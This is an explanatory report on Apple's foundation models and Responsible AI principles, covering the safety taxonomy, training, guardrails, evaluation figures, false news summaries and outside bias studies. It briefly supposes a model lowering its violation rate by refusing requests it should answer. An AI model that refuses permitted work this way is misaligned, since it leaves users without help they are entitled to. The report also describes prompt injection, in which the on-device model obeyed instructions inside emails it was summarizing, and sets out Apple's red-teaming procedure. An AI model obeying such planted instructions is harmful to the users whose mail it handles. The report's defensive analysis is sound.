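# Apple's foundation model reports and its Responsible AI principles

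## What are the two reports, and what do the four principles say?

Apple Intelligence is the set of AI features on Apple's phones, tablets and computers. The features rewrite text, summarize email and notifications, draw pictures for messages and carry out actions inside apps. They run on a family of general-purpose AI models, the Apple Foundation Models (AFM). Apple announced the first of these on June 10, 2024, at its yearly developer conference, and published a technical report on them, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, on July 29. It announced a second generation on June 9, 2025, and published *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025* on July 17. A third generation, which Apple built with Google, came in June 2026.

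The reports are mainly engineering documents about training data, model design, compression and test scores. Apple also lists four Responsible AI principles in each report: empower users, represent users, design with care, and protect privacy. The list is on the second page of the 2024 report and in the ninth of ten sections in the 2025 report.

### The models, the cloud and the adapters

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, or fragment of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers it uses to make predictions. Apple's on-device model has only about 3 billion parameters because it must share a phone's memory with everything else the phone is doing. Apple compressed the 2024 version from 16 bits per weight to an average of 3.7. According to Apple (2024), it could generate 30 tokens a second on an iPhone 15 Pro.

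The server model is larger and takes the harder requests. Neither report gives its parameter count, so nobody outside Apple knows how much larger it is. Apple trained the 2024 version on 8,192 of Google's TPU chips, so it was already using Google's hardware before the companies' 2026 partnership.

Sending a request to a server normally means trusting whoever runs the server. Apple tries to avoid this by running its server model on a cloud system called Private Cloud Compute. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the system as keeping personal data out of reach of everyone but the user. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2026, summarizes the system's five requirements: a server must keep nothing once it has answered; the guarantees must rest on technology, not staff rules; no administrator may have a back door into a running machine; an attacker must not be able to single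 out one person's requests; and outside researchers must be able to check the software.

A model with 3 billion parameters cannot be very good at everything, so Apple uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to fit it to each feature with an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the base model. For example, one of the on-device model's weight matrices has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 9.4 million numbers. Apple leaves this matrix unchanged and trains only two thin matrices, one 3,072 by 16 and the other 16 by 3,072, whose product is added to it. Together, the two hold about 98,000 numbers. A whole adapter takes up tens of megabytes, and the device can load one for a task and then swap it for another.

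For email summaries, for example, Apple's designers wrote a specification for what a summary should look like. The base model could summarize well enough, but Apple's engineers found it hard to make it follow the specification strictly. So they collected sample emails, messages and notifications from public datasets, outside vendors and within Apple, and had the server model summarize them. They used simple rules to filter out summaries with the wrong length, format or point of view, and other models to check harder matters, such as whether a summary followed from the original. They trained the adapter on the roughly one tenth of summaries that passed.

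The engineers also found a safety problem. When an email contained a question or an instruction, the on-device model tended to answer or obey it instead of summarizing the email. This weakness is usually called prompt injection, and anyone who can send an email can try to exploit it. The server model did not do this, so Apple added that model's summaries of such emails to the adapter's training data.

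### What changed in 2025

The second generation accepts images as well as text. A user can, for example, point a phone at a flyer and have the event added to a calendar. Apple designed the models for 16 languages according to the 2025 report, or 15 according to the company's announcement a month earlier (Apple, 2025).

Apple also rebuilt the server model as a "parallel-track mixture of experts". It split the network into several smaller ones, called tracks, which run side by side and exchange results only occasionally. In many of the tracks' layers, only a few specialized parts, called experts, process each token. The design reduces waiting because the chips exchange results less often. A conventional way of spreading a model with L layers over several chips requires 2L exchanges between them. Tracks that exchange results once every D layers require only L/D, which is 87.5% fewer when D is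 4.

The Foundation Models framework, which gives app developers free and direct access to the on-device model, is probably the most important change for the principles. Apple used to choose every use of its models itself, but outside developers now choose some of them. Apple's built-in safety filters apply to these uses, and Apple advises that the model is not a general-knowledge chatbot.

### What each principle commits Apple to

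Under *empower users*, Apple commits to finding areas where it can use AI responsibly, building tools there for specific needs, and respecting how people choose to use them. In practice this means preferring narrow tools, and the 2024 report gives a safety reason for doing so: a team that has clearly defined what a feature is for can more easily see where it might go wrong. Apple does not list any areas it would avoid or explain how far its respect for users' choices extends when a user wants something harmful.

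*Represent users* is weaker. Apple has the "goal of representing users around the globe authentically" and works "continuously to avoid perpetuating stereotypes and systemic biases". Apple could keep its word by working on the problem, even if a product fell well short on both counts. The principle doesn't define authentic representation or include a measure of bias.

*Design with care* covers every stage of development, from design and training to quality evaluation. Apple promises to take precautions to identify how people might misuse its tools or how the tools might cause harm, and to keep improving the tools with the help of user feedback. It does not say what it will do if it finds a serious danger, or how quickly it will act.

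*Protect privacy* is the most definite of the four principles because it includes a factual claim that could turn out to be false: Apple does not use its users' private personal data or their interactions to train its foundation models. But the claim covers only the private data of Apple's users, not the personal details of people named on public web pages. Apple's crawler collects such pages, and Apple filters out "certain categories" of identifying information. Apple also does not distinguish between users' "interactions", which it says it will not train on, and "user feedback", which it says it will use to improve its tools.

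The four principles do not include any threshold, such as a rate of harmful answers above which Apple would hold a feature back. They also do not specify which person or committee is responsible for applying them, or when Apple would withhold a model. The closest the 2024 report comes is a remark that the results of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, can influence "shipping readiness decisions". Academics, ethicists, lawyers and trust-and-safety specialists contribute to Apple's policies, but Apple does not say who makes the final decision. Principles are general by nature, and Apple may well keep exact limits in internal documents, but outsiders cannot check whether it follows limits it has not published.

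### Where two principles conflict

Apple acknowledges in the 2024 report that respecting how people use a tool can conflict with preventing its misuse. The company keeps an internal list of sensitive content, called its safety taxonomy, but does not block everything on it. Apple says doing so could conflict with "respecting how our users choose to use these tools".

If someone receives a threatening email full of slurs, a summary feature that did not summarize it would leave them unaware of the threat, and one that repeated the slurs would put those slurs in a notification. The user wants neither, and a blanket rule about slurs would not help.

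Apple sets limits feature by feature. Features that work as tools on the user's own material may be more permissive, while those that might produce content beyond what the user asked for may need tighter limits. Across all features, Apple aims to block illegal content and treat self-harm with special care. In an example from the 2025 report, a slur in a prompt may bring up a warning in the writing tools but may stop the software from making a Genmoji, a custom emoji that AI draws from a description.

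This approach is reasonable, but it distinguishes between features rather than users. A novelist writing a violent character and a man writing abuse to a colleague can use the same writing tool, and the principles do not establish which of the two should take priority when Apple sets the tool's limits. Someone who knows all four principles still could not predict what a given feature will refuse.

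### How the wording changed

The four principles have barely changed in two years. Three are worded identically in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the two changes that are, or seem to be, substantive are both in the fourth, *design with care*.

In 2024 Apple promised to "continuously and proactively improve" its tools. Since the 2025 announcement it has promised to "continuously monitor and proactively improve" them. The new wording adds a duty to monitor, but *protect privacy* limits what that can involve. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute so that it cannot see what people ask, so it cannot look for misuse there by reading requests. The 2025 report describes monitoring "with the help of submitted user feedback", such as a thumbs-down on a generated picture, but people who misuse a tool on purpose are unlikely to send feedback about it. Apple also uses evaluation data and metrics that it does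 not specify.

In 2026 Apple changed its wording from precautions "at every stage of our process" to precautions "throughout our process". The change looks merely editorial, because Apple still claims, in the sentence that introduces the list, to use the principles "at every stage" of developing its features and models.

### The 2026 models and Google's part in them

The models changed far more than the principles did. In 2024, Apple promised a much improved version of Siri, its voice assistant, and then struggled to deliver it. According to Axios' *Apple debuts software updates amid Siri overhaul* (2026), the company fell behind in AI and made a deal to use Google's Gemini models. On June 8, 2026, Apple announced five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google".

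| Model | Where it runs | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | 3 billion parameters; successor to the on-device model of the two reports |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On Apple's most capable devices | 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion work at a time; used for voices and dictation, among other things |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's chips | The general server model |
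| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's chips | Makes and edits images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Private Cloud Compute, on NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud | Complex reasoning and tasks in which the model uses software tools |

It is hard to say how much of this is Google's work. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's engineers wrote that they drew on "the technologies behind" Gemini, which could mean a lot or a little. Apple did contribute its own designs. AFM 3 Cloud develops the parallel-track design of 2025, and Core Advanced uses a technique from Apple's researchers for loading only the parts of a model that a request needs. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, told reporters that no Gemini client code runs on the iPhone and that the new Siri uses nothing from Google Assistant, according to MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*. That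 rules out Google's consumer products, but not Google's technology inside the models. Julien Simon, an independent writer who measured Core Advanced from the outside on a Mac, reports one trace of that technology in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (2026). The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, has the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3, one of Google's open models.

The privacy principle cites "groundbreaking infrastructure like Private Cloud Compute", which in 2024 meant Apple's chips in Apple's data centers. With AFM 3 Cloud Pro, it also includes machines in another company's data centers, with NVIDIA graphics chips, Intel processors and a Google security chip. Apple keeps control of the software, and its devices will send data only to servers whose software Apple has cryptographically approved. For hardware that could leak user data if tampered with, Apple requires proof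 from at least two independent vendors' security systems. Not all of this was in place at the announcement, and Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer preview.

The test results in the 2024 and 2025 reports are for models that Apple has since replaced. Apple promised a separate technical report for the new model family. Apple released the new software on September 14, 2026, and brought the new Siri to more languages on October 26.

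Developers' access has also changed. In 2025 Apple gave them a toolkit for training their own adapters. Simon found that the 2026 systems no longer support developers' adapters, although Apple still uses adapters for its own features. The page for Apple's *Foundation Models framework* now describes it as a way to build "any large language model" into an app, so an app that uses the framework need not run on an Apple model.

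## How does Apple say it puts the principles into practice?

Apple starts from its safety taxonomy, an internal list of sensitive and harmful content. Its staff use the list to write policies, direct testers and grade what the models produce. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, the 2024 report, the list had 12 categories and 51 subcategories, covering content such as slurs, illegal activities, adult sexual material and graphic violence. By the 2025 report, it had fewer categories (6) but more subcategories (58). Apple does not explain the change, but it probably regrouped the list.

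The taxonomy also helps put the principle *represent users* into practice. The 2025 list includes the area "Algorithmic Biases and Stereotypes", so a tester can report a stereotype in the same way as a slur.

### A policy for each feature

The taxonomy only identifies content that needs care, and each feature has its own policy for handling that content. When Apple writes a policy, it considers how severe a harm would be and whether it would affect some groups more than others.

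Apple's greater tolerance for tools that work on the user's own text makes sense because the user has already supplied any sensitive content. If a nurse asks the writing tools to proofread notes about a patient's overdose, a refusal would protect nobody and leave the typos in. When someone asks for a picture of "a nurse", however, the model has to choose a sex, an age and a skin color that the request left open, so any stereotype in the picture comes from the software.

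Some features fall in between, such as a tool that makes an email more forceful, which works on the user's text but also adds new words. Apple has not published its policy for any single feature, so it is hard to know how it treats such cases.

### Filtering the training data

Apple filters web pages before training a model on them, but avoids filtering too much. It uses simple rules and trained classifiers to remove pornography, profanity, spam and financial data, and lawyers review each source of data.

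One reason is that all the features share the same base model. If Apple removed every page about drugs, no feature could handle the subject well, and Apple could not fix that later by rewriting a policy. The other reason is that a model needs to be trained on some harmful content to deal with it. A model trained without any examples of a slur would have trouble leaving it out of a summary. Apple also cites earlier work by Meta's Llama 2 team, which suggested that lighter filtering at this stage can help with safety training later.

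This makes sense, but it leaves the base model able to produce content that Apple does not want in some features. Later training and filters have to do much of the work of preventing that.

In 2025 Apple further relaxed some of its filtering rules and relied more on classifiers tuned for each language, mainly to improve quality, because the cruder rules were discarding good text. It still removed profanity and unsafe material.

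### Safety in post-training

Apple post-trains the model in two stages to teach it how to respond. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from prompts paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Apple then trains the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for behaving too differently from how it did before RLHF.

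The reward model gives each answer a score, r. Apple takes the probability that a grader will prefer answer A to answer B to be

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if A is ahead by 2. Graders also record how much better the preferred answer is, and grade each answer separately for following instructions, conciseness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Apple uses all these grades to train the reward model.

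Apple trains and tests safety together with many other tasks, rather than in a separate stage at the end, to balance helpfulness against harm. It includes adversarial prompts, which are written to provoke a harmful, insensitive or false response, in both stages. In 2024, over 10% of the training data was adversarial or related to safety or sensitive topics. This data included labeled conversations, preference ratings and answers that people had rewritten, and Apple used some of it to generate more.

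The 10% figure is evidence of effort, but it's hard to tell how much without the total number of examples. Mixing safety with everything else also has a drawback, because if a single score covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, a very useful answer may score well despite being somewhat harmful. How often this happens depends on how graders weigh the two, and therefore on their instructions.

Some of those instructions have leaked. Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines* describes a confidential 170-page guide, dated January 27, 2025, that human reviewers use to score a digital assistant's replies. The criteria include truthfulness, harmfulness, conciseness and overall satisfaction. They are close to those listed in the 2024 report, so the leak is useful outside evidence that Apple's graders work roughly as Apple describes. The leaked guide was version 3.3. Search Engine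 Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) dates version 3.1 to September 23, 2024, and version 3.2 to November 11, so Apple issued three versions in about four months.

Apple found in the 2025 report that, even with a long guide, graders' preferences differed on about 20–30% of the preference data, usually where the prompt was subjective, difficult or obscure. In response, it chose text prompts on which it expected graders to agree more, and the resulting model scored better on several tests. Apple does not say how many of the disputed prompts concerned safety, but questions about what is offensive are often subjective. On such questions, a model trained on the majority's preference may still give an answer that many people dislike.

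Apple tests the code its models generate by running it. Because that code might be malicious, Apple treats all of it as unsafe and runs it in a locked-down environment with no access to the internet or to Apple's internal services.

### An example: summarizing an email

General training gives every feature the same starting point. Apple then adds safety examples when it trains the adapter for a particular feature.

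To stop the on-device model from obeying instructions inside an email it was summarizing, Apple's engineers first used simple rules to pick out a large set of emails that contained questions or instructions. They then trained the model's adapter on the server model's summaries of these emails, so that it would report instructions instead of following them. For instance, a good summary of an email asking the reader to send a password would mention the request.

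Apple also added training data to make the same adapter less likely to amplify harmful content. A short summary can make such content more prominent than it was in the original. For example, an insult that is easy to miss in the ninth paragraph of an email stands out in a one-line notification.

Neither measure guarantees protection against prompt injection. The adapter learns from examples, and an attacker can write an email unlike any of them. In 2025 Apple still listed prompt injection among the risks inherent in foundation models and said it was still working on the problem.

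### Guardrail models

Since training cannot rule out a harmful answer, Apple also uses separate guardrail models. These check a request for harmful content before it reaches the main model, then check the main model's answer.

Simon found signs of this arrangement on a MacBook Pro in October 2026. The Mac ran a safety process separate from the main model. The process held a safety classifier and an image guard, each with 300 million parameters, which had their own smaller tokenizer. The system log also contained references to a text sanitizer and a deny-list of output tokens.

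After a long request, the safety process used 0.7 of the 2.0 gibibytes of memory that Apple's models held. That is about a third, which is a lot to use for safety on a computer with scarce memory. Simon points out that keeping the safety models separate also lets Apple update them without changing the main model. But he did not open the model files, and inferred what the two models do from their names. His observation is good evidence that Apple runs separate safety models, but not that they work well.

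### Red teaming

Apple uses red teaming to look for whatever the training and guardrails have missed. The basic task for a human tester in 2024 went as follows:

1. Apple assigns the tester a category from the safety taxonomy and one or more types of attack.
2. The tester writes an input of that type, intended to make the model produce content from that category.
3. If the model does not produce it, the tester can continue the conversation for a fixed number of turns.
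4. The tester rates how harmful the output was and lists any taxonomy categories that appeared in it.
5. The tester gives a confidence score for these ratings.

Assigning categories ensures that testers don't all try the same few things. The confidence score helps Apple separate clear failures from doubtful ones. The limit on turns is the obvious weakness, because a real attacker can continue past it. Apple doesn't publish the limit.

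A second weakness is that testers who start from a list will mostly find problems that are on it. To compensate, Apple also asks testers to look for harmful responses that no policy covers yet, and uses what they find to write new policies. It also uses language models to generate attacks automatically, because these attacks can reveal gaps that people would not think of. Separate projects test individual features, with guidelines based on each feature's policy and the engineers' concerns.

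The testers are Apple staff and outside workers. Reading and writing this material can be distressing, so Apple makes the work voluntary, limits the hours per week and offers health and well-being support at any time of day.

### More languages in 2025

As Apple Intelligence expanded to more languages, Apple had to adapt each layer of its safety work because much of what makes language offensive does not translate. A harmless word in one country can be a slur in another, and a machine translation of a slur may not be a slur.

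Apple says it began with multilingual safety training for the base models, then added safety data to the adapters for individual features. It trained the guardrail models on language-specific data and built datasets for culture-specific risks and stereotypes. It also consulted legal, language and cultural experts and had people red-team the features for each locale.

For its safety tests, Apple used machine translation and generated text, and had native speakers refine the results. It took more care with some of its tests of general ability, having native speakers write hundreds of new prompts in each language after graders complained that translated ones sounded unnatural. Having native speakers correct a translation is much better than using it raw, but the original still determines which subjects come up, so a test that began in English may miss an insult that exists only in Korean.

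The post-training data was also mostly English. In both stages, Apple drew 80% of its examples from English data and 20% from multilingual data. This split is a reason to want separate safety results for each language, although it covers all post-training, not just safety, and skills learned in English can carry over to other languages. In its June 2026 announcement, Apple described much the same approach for the third generation, with "language-specific guardrail models" and red teaming across all supported locales.

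When testers find a new problem, Apple can address it before the next model is ready by adding terms to an overrides list. A feature will then handle those terms specially, for example by showing a warning. The list is quick to change and its effects are easy to predict. But it works best as a temporary repair, because people can misspell words or invent new ones, and matching words doesn't distinguish using a slur from complaining about it.

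### Guardrails for other companies' apps

The approach described so far depends on Apple knowing what each feature is for. Apple cannot know this for every app that uses the Foundation Models framework, its toolkit for outside developers. In 2025 it therefore built guardrails into the framework to check both input and output, which it describes as enforcing "a base level of safety".

Anything beyond that is up to the developer. Apple has published design guidelines for generative AI, and developers can report problems through its Feedback Assistant. But an app that summarizes medical records or talks to teenagers needs its own policy and tests, and a small developer is unlikely to have lawyers, ethicists and red teamers as Apple does. The principles probably have less effect in these apps than in Apple's own.

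### Keeping personal data out of training

Apple excludes its users' private data from training, so the main privacy risk in training comes from public web pages. Its crawler does not collect pages that require a login or payment. Apple (2026) says in *Datasets used for Apple's generative AI systems and services* that its filters remove personal information such as social security and credit card numbers.

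Such numbers are easy to detect because they have a standard format that software can recognize. A blog post about a neighbor's illness has no such format, so some personal information surely gets through. People can object to the use of a web page that contains their personal data if they know the page exists.

Apple says it takes steps to verify that the human-written examples it uses in post-training contain no personally identifiable information. It also anonymized the emails and messages from vendors and its own staff that it used to train the summarization adapter.

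### Learning from users without reading their data

It is hard for a company to improve a product without knowing how people use it. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes Apple's partial solution, differential privacy, which is a mathematical method for learning about a group while revealing very little about any one member. Apple uses it only with people who have opted in to share Device Analytics, its program for collecting usage data.

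In a simplified example, Apple wants to know what share of phones have seen a certain phrase. Each phone flips a virtual coin and sends the true answer if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the phone flips again and sends "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. A phone that has seen the phrase therefore sends "yes" 75% of the time, and one that hasn't sends "yes" 25% of the time, so a single "yes" is only weak evidence that the phone has seen the phrase. But if 30% of a million phones send "yes", Apple can subtract the 25 percentage points due to chance and double the remaining 5, which gives an estimate of 10%.

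Under differential privacy, one person's data can change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. In the example the factor is 75/25, or 3, so ε is about 1.1. Apple does not give its own ε in the post, but it says that hundreds of people must use the same term before Apple can discover it, and that the signals carry no IP address or identifier that could link them to an Apple account.

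Apple first used this for Genmoji. It learned which kinds of requests were popular, such as those that combine several things ("dinosaur in a cowboy hat"), and tested its models on them.

Emails are too long for this method, so Apple has a language model write a large number of artificial emails, such as an invitation to play tennis. It converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents features such as topic, language and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of participating devices. Each device compares them with a few of the user's recent emails, picks the closest match and sends back only a noisy signal of its choice. Apple learns which artificial emails were chosen most often overall and can use them to generate training or test data. If the tennis email is chosen often, Apple might write a version about soccer and run another round.

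In the narrow sense, this does not break Apple's promise not to use private data or interactions in training, because no real email leaves the device and the model trains only on artificial text. But if users opt in, their real emails influence which artificial ones Apple chooses, and so have an indirect effect on training. Apple itself says that the process "helps us train our models".

Apple states this publicly. Its 2026 training data disclosure covers the promise in one paragraph and "aggregate consumer information" in another. On a privacy page dated September 14, 2026, Apple also explains that the aggregated trends can concern "the content processed by Apple Intelligence". The four principles, however, contain only the promise. Users who want to make sure their emails are not used can turn off Device Analytics sharing in the device's settings.

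## How often did the models give harmful answers, and what do the figures show?

Apple's violation rates come from a test it ran in 2024 on the first generation of its models, which it has replaced twice since. Its staff put together over a thousand adversarial prompts on harmful content, sensitive topics and factual accuracy, and human graders judged whether each model's answers broke Apple's safety policy. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, the 2024 report, gives violation rates of 7.5% for the on-device model and 6.3% for the server model, both lower than the rate for any rival tested.

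Apple also ran a side-by-side evaluation on its safety prompts. Graders saw two unlabeled answers to the same prompt, one from Apple's model and one from a rival, and chose the one they preferred. The table lists each Apple model before the five rivals Apple compared it with.

| Model | Violation rate | Graders preferred Apple's answer | Tie | Graders preferred the rival's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
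| Apple on-device | 7.5% | | | |
| Gemma-7B (Google) | 13.6% | 42.9% | 41.5% | 15.6% |
| Gemma-2B (Google) | 13.9% | 54.0% | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3-8B (Meta) | 21.8% | 61.2% | 29.0% | 9.8% |
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 24.4% | 60.4% | 30.0% | 9.6% |
| Mistral-7B (Mistral) | 51.3% | 70.6% | 23.2% | 6.2% |
| Apple server | 6.3% | | | |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 22.6% | 59.4% | 29.2% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3-70B (Meta) | 27.9% | 67.0% | 25.1% | 7.9% |
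| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 28.8% | 62.2% | 28.7% | 9.1% |
| DBRX-Instruct (Databricks) | 43.7% | 64.4% | 28.6% | 7.0% |
| Mixtral-8x22B (Mistral) | 47.5% | 66.8% | 24.5% | 8.7% |

Chance does not explain Apple's lead. For a rate p measured on n prompts, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 1,000 prompts, a harmful-answer rate of 7.5% has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. The margin for Gemma-7B, the closest rival, is about 2.1 points. The gap between the two rates is 6.1 points, give or take 2.7. Apple's two models differ by only 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error, so the test is not good evidence that the server model was safer than the on-device one.

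### Apple's prompts and Apple's rules

The formula accounts only for chance in which prompts ended up in the test, not for the possibility that the test suits one company's models better than another's.

To save time and money, Apple dropped "easy" prompts, those that consistently drew harmless answers from different versions of its model. This probably made its own models look worse, because it did not also drop the prompts that were easy for GPT-4 or Gemma. An ordinary user would not have seen the 7.5% rate either, since the prompts were hostile and the easy ones had been removed.

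The grading favors Apple, and this is probably the bigger effect. The graders applied Apple's policy, and Apple had trained its models on adversarial examples selected to fit that policy, while its rivals trained theirs on different rules. If OpenAI wants its model to answer a certain medical question in full and Apple wants its model to be cautious, a full answer from GPT-4 can count as a violation even though it is what OpenAI intended.

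The test prompts may also have resembled Apple's training data. Apple says that attacks found in automatic red teaming can go directly into either its training data or its tests. It removes its evaluation prompts from the training data, so its models probably weren't trained on the exact prompts, but they may well have been trained on similar ones. We can't tell how much of the gap comes from this without a test that uses someone else's prompts and rules.

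According to 9to5Mac, Politico reported that Apple's March 2025 guidelines for graders added vaccines and elections to a list of "sensitive" topics. Apple denied changing its overall approach. If the report is right, graders in 2025 may have judged the same answer differently from graders in 2024.

### What a single rate leaves out

A rate of 7.5% on 1,000 prompts is 75 bad answers. Apple combined harmful content, sensitive topics and factuality in one number without a breakdown, so these could all be factual mistakes or all be instructions for hurting someone. The on-device model is too small to store much factual information, so factual errors may well make up much of its total. If so, the model was less dangerous but also less reliable than the figure would suggest.

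A model can also lower its violation rate by refusing more requests. One that refused every request would score close to zero but be useless. Apple did not report how often its models refused requests they should have answered.

The side-by-side test partly makes up for this, because Apple presents it as a measure of which answers were both safe and helpful. Graders preferred the rivals' answers on at most 15.6% of the prompts. They should have preferred them more often if Apple's models had mostly refused while the rivals gave good, careful answers. The preferences also seem to reflect something that the violation rate doesn't measure, since Llama-3-70B broke Apple's policy much less often than Mixtral-8x22B did but lost to Apple's model about as often.

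In Apple's test of general ability, graders compared answers to 1,393 prompts, most of them about everyday tasks such as writing and coding. They preferred GPT-4's answers to the server model's by 38.8% to 29.3%. On the safety prompts, they preferred the server model's answers by 62.2% to 9.1%. So the graders did not simply favor Apple's style, and a model that constantly refused requests would probably have done worse on everyday tasks.

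Neither set of prompts was designed to catch needless refusals. Catching them would require harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen process on a Mac. Refusing is often the right answer to an adversarial prompt, so refusing too readily does little to worsen a model's score.

In its 2024 announcement, Apple wrote that it understood "the limitation of our safety benchmark", given how much language models can do, and that it was continuing to red-team its models.

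### The tested models and the shipped ones

Apple evaluated its models at 16 bits per weight and without adapters. On phones, the on-device model was compressed and ran with adapters and guardrail models, so its violation rate there could have been higher or lower than 7.5%.

Guardrails should lower the rate of harmful answers, but compressing the models might raise it. Apple trains adapters to recover the quality lost in compression, and reported that the 2024 models came close to their original performance. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025* gives scores for the second generation before and after compression. Compressing the on-device model from 16 bits to 2 lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 67.8 to 64.4. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions precisely, fell from 85.1 to 82.3. The server model,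 which Apple compressed less, lost 0.8 points on MMLU and gained 1.1 on IFEval.

These losses are small and do not measure safety. Compression that makes a model slightly worse at following instructions may also make it slightly worse at following its safety training, but Apple has not published a violation rate for a compressed model. The guardrails probably had a larger effect than the compression, in which case Apple's features were safer than the models it tested without them.

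### No safety figures in 2025 or 2026

In 2025 Apple described more safety testing than before but published none of the results. It tested the foundation models and each feature before release, using staff, outside graders and automatic grading. It built sets of high-risk and sensitive prompts for tasks such as summarizing, answering questions and brainstorming. It designed tests for individual features around what could go wrong for a user. It also compared its foundation models with other companies' models, as it had in 2024.

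The 2025 report includes side-by-side results on general quality, against seven rival models and for three groups of languages and regions, but no violation rate and no side-by-side results on safety prompts. Image input and outside developers' apps had also created new ways for the models to fail since the 2024 test.

In June 2026 Apple wrote that its latest models "show significant progress" in alignment with its Responsible AI approach. It gave no figure for this progress, although in the same announcement it rated its new synthetic voice at 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for the old one. Apple had also published no safety score for 2025, so readers had no baseline for comparison. Apple promised a technical report later that summer with "updated evaluations and benchmarks", but did not specify whether they would cover safety.

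Apple may have innocent reasons for leaving the figures out. It keeps revising its taxonomy and removing easy prompts, so a rate from 2025 would not be comparable with one from 2024. Publishing any rate of harmful answers also risks bad headlines, especially if competitors publish nothing similar. But Apple could have compared its models with rivals' models on the same prompts in the same year, as it did in 2024.

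### False news summaries

Apple published one other safety figure in 2024, this one for an actual feature. It reported that its summarization adapter "did not amplify sensitive content in over 99% of targeted adversarial examples", but did not give the number of examples. It also admitted that summaries sometimes dropped important nuance.

The feature soon ran into a different problem when it misreported the news. In December 2024, in the week Apple Intelligence launched in the UK, an iPhone combined several BBC alerts into one notification that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple and reported that the rest of the notification, about Syria and South Korea, was accurate. In November, a journalist had posted a similar summary of New York Times alerts, which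 read "Netanyahu arrested". The International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest.

Apple first responded to the BBC's complaint in January, when it promised an update to make clearer which text was an AI summary. Engadget's *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta* quotes Apple's statement at the time that the features were in beta and that it was improving them "with the help of user feedback", a phrase that also appears in the principle *design with care*. User feedback is a poor safeguard against false headlines because people who believe a headline have no reason to report it.

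The promise of a label did not satisfy critics, and more errors followed, including one in a summary of Washington Post news. Later in January, Apple suspended summaries for all news and entertainment apps, starting with test versions of its software, and italicized summaries for other apps. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, the campaign group Reporters Without Borders wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines.

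No current language model could meet that standard, and Apple brought the summaries back without waiting for one that could. They returned in July 2025 in a test version of iOS 26, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. Users now had to choose whether to turn them on for news, and saw a warning in red that summarization "may change the meaning of original headlines". heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* soon reported new examples, which it described as ranging from funny to confusing. Apple kept the feature in the finished iOS 26, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*.

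The warning is honest, but readers who follow it have to open the article to verify the summary, and the summary was supposed to make that unnecessary.

The 99% figure did not cover these errors. Apple measured whether a summary made sensitive content, such as slurs and threats, more prominent than it had been in the original, but the Mangione summary reported an event that had not happened. Apple also tested adversarial examples chosen to provoke the problem, whereas the BBC's alerts were ordinary news.

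Apple tested for invented facts as part of its evaluation of summary quality. For each type of summary, graders checked 750 examples on five points: readability, completeness, faithfulness to the original, adherence to Apple's style rules and harmfulness. A summary that was poor on any of these counted as poor overall. According to the 2024 report, 10.0% of the notification summaries from Apple's model were poor, compared with 12.9% to 48.3% for the three rival models.

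Apple did not publish how many of the poor summaries were false rather than just clumsy. Even if only 1% of all summaries were false, someone who received 50 a day would see a false one every two days on average. Apple had evidence before the launch that a fair number of notification summaries would be poor, and it judged the feature good enough to release, though it later reversed that decision for news.

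### Outside tests for bias

Apple has not published a measure of how well it avoids stereotypes, which fall under its *represent users* principle. *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), a study by the nonprofit AI Forensics, provides some numbers for the on-device model. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* describes how the researchers got them.

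They first wrote 200 fictional news stories that mentioned the main character's ethnicity. They made four versions of each, changing only the ethnicity, and had the model summarize every version ten times, producing 8,000 summaries. The model in effect treated being White as the default, mentioning the character's ethnicity in 53% of summaries if the character was White, 64% if Black, 86% if Hispanic and 89% if Asian.

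The researchers then gave the model more than 70,000 texts about two people with different jobs and a pronoun that could refer to either. If a text says that a surgeon called a nurse because "she" was running late, the reader can't tell who was late, and a good summary would leave that open. The model picked one of the two people in 77% of cases, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes, compared with about 50% if it had chosen at random. About half of all the summaries contained a stereotyped guess.

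A third test used 900 ambiguous scenarios about traits such as religion, disability and sexual orientation. In one, a text mentioned two clients, one of them gay, and a positive test result that could have been either's. The model's summary attributed the result to the gay client. The model invented a connection like this in 15% of the scenarios, and 72% of those connections matched a stereotype.

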